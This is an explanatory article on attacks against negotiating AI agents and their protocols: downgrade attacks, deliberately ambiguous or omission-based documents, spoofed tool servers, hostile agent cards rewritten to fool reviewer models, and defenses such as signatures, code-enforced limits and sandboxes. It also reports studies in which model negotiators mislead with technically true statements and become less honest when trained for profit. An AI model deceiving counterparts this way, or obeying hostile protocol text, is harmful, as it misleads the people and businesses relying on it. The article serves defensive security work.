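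A counterpart can also push for a weaker protocol, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. Suppose the two companies added a required unit field to their protocol document last month. The supplier's agent could propose the old document, which still has a valid hash, or reject every structured document until the agents fall back on English, as Agora allows. Each refusal could be honest, so the buyer's agent may never recognize the pattern.

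Language models may be easy to push in this way. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements between model negotiators, more than what each side valued did. The study covered bargaining over deals, but an agent that opens with a weak draft protocol may well gain the same advantage.

The third attack is a text written to be read two ways, which need not contain any false statements. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) had three models decide whether contracts covered particular scenarios. All three gave different answers in only about 1% of cases, so models mostly read contracts alike. But when a contract lacked a clause about some situation, they often treated the omission as a refusal, which a hostile author could exploit. A supplier whose contract doesn't mention refunds might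 therefore lead the buyer's own agent to conclude that none are due.

### What a hash proves

If the supplier and the buyer compute the same hash, they normally hold the same text, provided nobody can construct two texts with one hash. Researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google constructed such a pair of files in 2017 for SHA-1, the hash function Agora uses. A hostile author could in principle negotiate with one text and later produce the other. The method leaves a stretch of gibberish in both files, which would look odd in a short agreement. Using a newer hash function such as SHA-256 avoids the problem.

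Even a sound hash doesn't show who wrote the text, whether a newer version exists, or how the other agent reads it. If the text states a price ambiguously, the hash helps a hostile supplier, because the supplier then has a record that the buyer accepted that wording.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents interpret terms the same way. Two agents apply a set of terms to the same sample events, and from then on they rely only on the terms they used alike. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a small model to moderate content by different standards. Only two of six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive", and restricting the agents to those cut their disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the restriction also left them without an approved term for "harmful" or "spam", which are important categories for a moderator.

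A hostile agent can pass such a test and then act on a different reading. The test is still useful if the agents sign their answers. A supplier that has confirmed in writing that 400 pays for 100 filters will find it hard to defend an invoice for 4,000.

### A threat analysis of four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, a February 2026 analysis by researchers at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compares MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP, following a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers listed twelve weaknesses, four for each of three stages: when an agent joins a network, while it operates, and when someone updates it. For each protocol, they scored the likelihood and impact of every weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 1 or 2 as low.

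| Protocol | Joining | Operation | Updates | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Highest, with Agora | High | High | Weak identity checks; no link between a tool's name and its provider; unsigned updates |
| A2A | Middle | Moderate | Medium to high, but mostly local | Login tokens limit the damage, but nobody checks whether a card's claims are true |
| Agora | Highest, with MCP | High | High | Agents declare their own identities; altered, fake or outdated protocol documents can spread |
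| ANP | Low to medium | Mixed | Lower than the others | Cryptographic identities, but gaps in checking the software built on top |

The protocols had few public deployments, so the scores come from specifications and expert judgment instead of recorded incidents. They indicate how little a design does to stop an attack, but not how often a company should expect one.

Nine of the twelve reasons given for Agora's scores concern negotiation or the documents it produces. Someone can alter the terms while the agents are negotiating. Natural-language negotiation leaks information about what each side wants. Permissions granted for a negotiation may outlast it, and generating new routines can run up unexpected costs. Later, agents may accept old hashes or fake updates, keep roles that an earlier document gave them, or diverge as different versions spread. The other three reasons (self-declared identities,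 duplicate names and patchy moderation) would apply to almost any open network.

Agora's hash exposes changes made to a document after the agents have agreed on it. An attacker can still act before the agreement or bypass the hash, for example by sending a new document with its own correct hash.

The comparison doesn't show that negotiation is the main danger. ANP also lets agents negotiate interfaces, but it generally scored better than Agora because its agents can prove who they are. MCP, which uses fixed schemas, did about as badly as Agora.

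The paper also reports an MCP experiment in which a client chose between two servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a payment tool with the same name. Each condition had 100 trials. A client that took the first match always chose the hostile server when it was listed first and never when it was listed second. When the hostile server copied the other's description and the client broke ties at random, the hostile server got 52 of the 100 payments. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. But they show that an agent can't tell from a correct schema whom it is paying.

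### How often attacks succeed

Liu and colleagues measured attacks by a participant with valid credentials and no special access. Each of their 975 tasks had a harmless version and a malicious one, in which the participant changed one thing it was allowed to publish or send. They ran the tasks with three models on A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), a centrally managed protocol from Ant Group. The ranges below cover the averages for the three models:

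| Protocol | Attack took hold locally | Share of those that changed the task's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 83–86% |
| ANP | 87–92% | 63–81% |
| BCS | 72–91% | 82–97% |

The first column overstates the harm because it counts a local success as soon as another agent selects a service that exaggerates its abilities, even if a later agent checks the service's answer and refuses to pay. On ANP, false content got through in 89–97% of cases but changed the outcome in only 7–19% of those. Misdirected messages got through in 57–67% of cases and changed the outcome in at least 92% of those. Agents seem much less likely to question where a message is going than to question a claim they read.

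Liu and colleagues' agents used published interfaces and simulated business records, so nobody has yet made similar measurements for attacks on the negotiation of the interface itself. I expect the local success rate would be high there too, because the attacker also writes part of the text.

After an attack, the victim also has to work out who was responsible, because a buyer can't hold a supplier to its contract without records that show the supplier was at fault. A model asked to name the responsible agent scored 0% using ANP's ordinary logs, 20% using A2A's and 69% using BCS's. The scores rose to between 93% and 100% when the logs also linked each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next.

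Better models will solve part of this. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that stronger models fall for planted instructions much less often. But it also describes structural flaws in the protocols, which stronger models don't fix. For example, if a protocol allows outdated documents, a stronger model can follow the rules and still accept one.

### Signing and reviewing the document

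A signature, unlike a hash, shows who issued a protocol document. If the signed text includes a version number and an expiry date, the buyer's software can refuse old versions automatically. These checks stop outsiders from substituting a document, but the supplier can still sign misleading text of its own. Liu and colleagues point out that signatures prove origin or access, and that neither gives the signer authority over a business decision.

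Another model will therefore usually have to review the document for the agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used a separate model with no tools and no memory, so that a hidden instruction could at worst spoil the review. In their test on the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the 28 untrustworthy ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards, which would make it nearly useless for screening.

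The best reviewer caught 97.0% of the attacks that researchers had inserted into real cards, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. On 260 invented malicious cards, however, the nine models' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. An attacker can also keep rewriting a text until a public model approves it, so a company shouldn't treat the better figures as a guarantee.

### Terms that the agent cannot give away

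A company can set minimum terms and enforce them outside the model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Organizational Control Layer* with a seller's agent that faced 50 difficult buyers. Some made absurdly low offers, some tried to get private information, and others tried to take over the seller's role. The seller's minimum price was 90, and the buyers could pay up to 120.

The seller, running on GPT-5.4-mini without controls, closed a deal in 94% of the negotiations but broke at least one rule in 88%. With ordinary code checking every proposal, it broke none of the coded rules, and 48 of the 50 negotiations ended in a valid deal, up from 6. When the seller proposed a price below 90, the code replaced it with 90 and checked again. This keeps the negotiation going but reveals the seller's minimum to any buyer that pushes hard enough. A more careful version would return to the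 seller's previous offer.

The count of zero violations covers only rules written as code. In a harder test, Shi and colleagues gave the seller a deliberately weak prompt and used a model to look for other violations, mostly of privacy. With the fixed rules alone, a seller running on Qwen-plus still committed a violation in 57.0% of its encounters with hostile buyers. Adding three rules, learned from earlier failures and tested before use, reduced this to 31.1% without blocking any harmless negotiations. Adding a rule from every group of candidates, including those that had failed testing, reduced it to 28.9% but interfered with 13.3% of harmless negotiations.

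The same approach works for protocols. The filter buyer's company could insist that every quote include its unit and that nobody change the protocol while an order is open. If the agents negotiate a formal protocol, a program can check both conditions before the buyer's agent accepts it. If they negotiate in English, a model has to judge whether the text meets the conditions, and the supplier may have written the text to mislead that model. Either way, the buyer has to be willing to walk away, because otherwise the supplier can remove these minimum conditions just by objecting to them.

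### Isolating generated code

When an agent turns a stranger's document into a program, it should run that program in a *sandbox*, an environment without access to the company's files, passwords or network. If the document tricked the model into writing code that steals data, the code could not read the company's data or send it out.

A sandbox doesn't make the program correct. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network software from specifications and then attacked the results. One program was a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. A resolver can guard against forged replies by randomly mixing capital and small letters in each question and rejecting any reply that doesn't repeat the pattern, which a forger elsewhere on the network can't see. When asked, 13 of the 14 models that wrote a resolver named this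 check, but none of the 42 resolvers included it.

The specification hadn't mentioned the check. After the researchers added it, that attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%. Deleting a rule that was in the specification weakened the programs in other places as well. All the programs ran in a sandbox without network access during these tests, but the sandbox didn't affect whether they accepted a forged reply.

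A hostile author could attack by leaving out a necessary precaution. Suppose the supplier's document never tells the buyer to reject a second invoice for the same order. The buyer's model might list that precaution if asked, and still write a program that pays twice. Reviewers looking for suspicious instructions would find none, so the buyer needs its own list of requirements to compare with the document.

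### Why an agent would follow the protocol

All these defenses guard against a possible attacker, but most suppliers are merely self-interested. Session types guarantee that an exchange *can* finish without a deadlock, but they give a self-interested supplier no reason to continue once it has been paid.

*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a language for choreographies that are also games. (It is unrelated to PACT, Sharma's proposal for delivery bonds.) The paper's example is a book sale. In an ordinary choreography, the buyer sends a title, the seller computes a price with a fixed formula, and the buyer accepts any price below its budget. This describes the messages well but not how people make choices. A real seller might raise the price for an eager customer, and a real buyer might turn down a poor book it could afford.

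Pact adds choices, utilities and beliefs about the world. In simplified notation, the sale becomes:

```
world   chooses  quality         how good the book is
buyer   values   quality         what the buyer cares about
buyer   sends    title
seller  chooses  price           a decision, no longer a formula
seller  sends    price
buyer   chooses  yes or no       a decision, no longer a budget test
if yes:  exchange the book for the price
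```

In the line about utility, the buyer discloses only that it cares about quality, not how much, because no sensible buyer would tell a seller that. Each agent privately fills in its own estimates and works out whether the deal is worth joining. The declarations also help the agents negotiate. If a buyer never says it values the book, it invites proposals in which it pays and gets nothing.

### The market for lemons

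Gopinathan and colleagues wrote a solver that computes how each side should act, given what it believes about the other. Only the seller can see the book's quality. The buyer's gain is the quality it expects minus the price, and the seller's gain is the price multiplied by the chance that the buyer believes the book is good.

The simplest buyer takes a high price as a strong sign of quality, so it accepts expensive books more readily. A seller that anticipates this charges a high price for every book, good or bad. A buyer that expects this gives the price less weight. With each round of this reasoning the solver adds, the buyer's chance of accepting depends less on the price.

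This reproduces part of the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that bad used cars ("lemons") can drive out good ones. Suppose half of all filters are good and worth 40 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 10. A buyer that can't tell them apart will pay at most 25, the average value. If good filters cost 30 to make, their makers leave the market, buyers realize that only bad filters remain, and the price falls to 10. The seller in the Pact example has no costs, so a seller of good books never has a reason to leave. The solver therefore reproduces the loss of trust in prices, but not the collapse of the market.

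A game contains only the choices its author thought to include, and the example also leaves out the most important temptation in the filter trade. Its last line exchanges the book and the money in a single step, so neither party can choose to cheat. In the programs generated from the ordinary version, the seller sends the book first and then waits for payment.

The outcome of the filter trade changes once the model includes the supplier's choice not to ship. If the supplier has already been paid 4,000 and expects no further orders, it gains more by keeping the filters than by shipping them, so a buyer that thinks one step ahead won't pay. The protocol has no deadlocks and every message has the right type, but rational agents still won't trade. To fix this, the designer has to make cheating less profitable, for instance through future orders or a bond that the supplier loses if it doesn't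 ship.

Pact was still an early design when Gopinathan and colleagues presented it in mid-2026. They had a working solver, but they had not yet formally defined the language's meaning or proved that the translation from protocols to games is correct. They also left for future work an automatic check of whether a protocol gives everyone a reason to follow it.

### Agents that bargain badly and mislead anyway

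A game-theoretic analysis depends on its assumptions about how the players behave, and language models do not always behave as theory assumes. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of five models haggle over groceries. In some trials, one side knew the other's price limit, while the other side had only a rough idea of its counterpart's. The less-informed buyers got 58–70% of the gains and the less-informed sellers got 62–68%, whereas theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of them.

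The opening offers explain this. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit often opened with a demand beyond it, while informed agents opened with milder demands and conceded more. The informed agents did try to use what they knew. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness), they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant "misleading but technically true". That description also fits a protocol text written to be read two ways. Their counterparts were somewhat too trusting, though this didn't cost them money in these trials.

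That could change with training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximize its profit, it became a better but less honest bargainer. Training the buyer and the seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favored the seller and left the two sides with less in total. Companies will want agents that get good prices, so a buyer should probably expect the agents it meets to become more aggressive and less honest.

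### Must the agreement be formal?

Gopinathan and colleagues conclude that "the output of negotiation must be a formal object", because they consider agreements in natural language ambiguous, unenforceable and open to manipulation. Enforcement is the weakest of these three reasons, since courts enforce contracts written in English, and a formal protocol doesn't make a party deliver what it agreed to.

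Their point about manipulation is much stronger. An ordinary program can read a formal protocol, and it won't follow instructions hidden in a comment. Fixed formats also make it harder for attackers to hide. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) compared the answers of eight honest agents and two attackers on fact-checking tasks. In free text, the honest agents' answers varied so much that a typical attacker's answers fell within their normal range. When the agents had to answer in six words or fewer, the honest variation shrank by a factor of about 20, while the attackers' answers stayed as far from the honest ones as before.

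One argument for natural language is that it can help in situations nobody foresaw. If a flood closes the supplier's warehouse, a formal protocol without a branch for floods doesn't specify what to do, while an English contract gives a reader some idea of what the parties wanted. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether models can use such clues to predict how people would fill gaps in contracts. For one contract, involving an artist, a model that saw only the title did barely better than chance. In one comparison, adding the contract's text raised accuracy to 82%. But on another question, humans beat the models by a wide margin, presumably because the models relied too heavily on a clause about prices. A supplier that knew of this weakness could word its price clause to exploit it.

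English also takes little work to set up. For a single order of filters, writing and checking a protocol could be more trouble than the occasional misunderstanding. English also tolerates small mistakes in form. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a program scored 30 free-text negotiations by a small model and counted 3 as failing to reach agreement. A person who read the transcripts found that two of the three had ended in a clear agreement. The program missed one of these because the agent had written the required word "ACCEPT" on the wrong line.

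Those negotiators weren't trying to cheat each other, though. When one side is, it can exploit the other's forgiveness. If a buyer's agent will accept any wording that seems to mean yes, a hostile supplier can look for such wording that commits it to nothing. So "must" is too strong for a cheap purchase from a familiar supplier, but about right for the price, the unit and the order of payment in a large deal with a stranger. The parties can still attach a page of English explaining what the deal is for, which people can consult after a flood, as long as no agent generates code from it.
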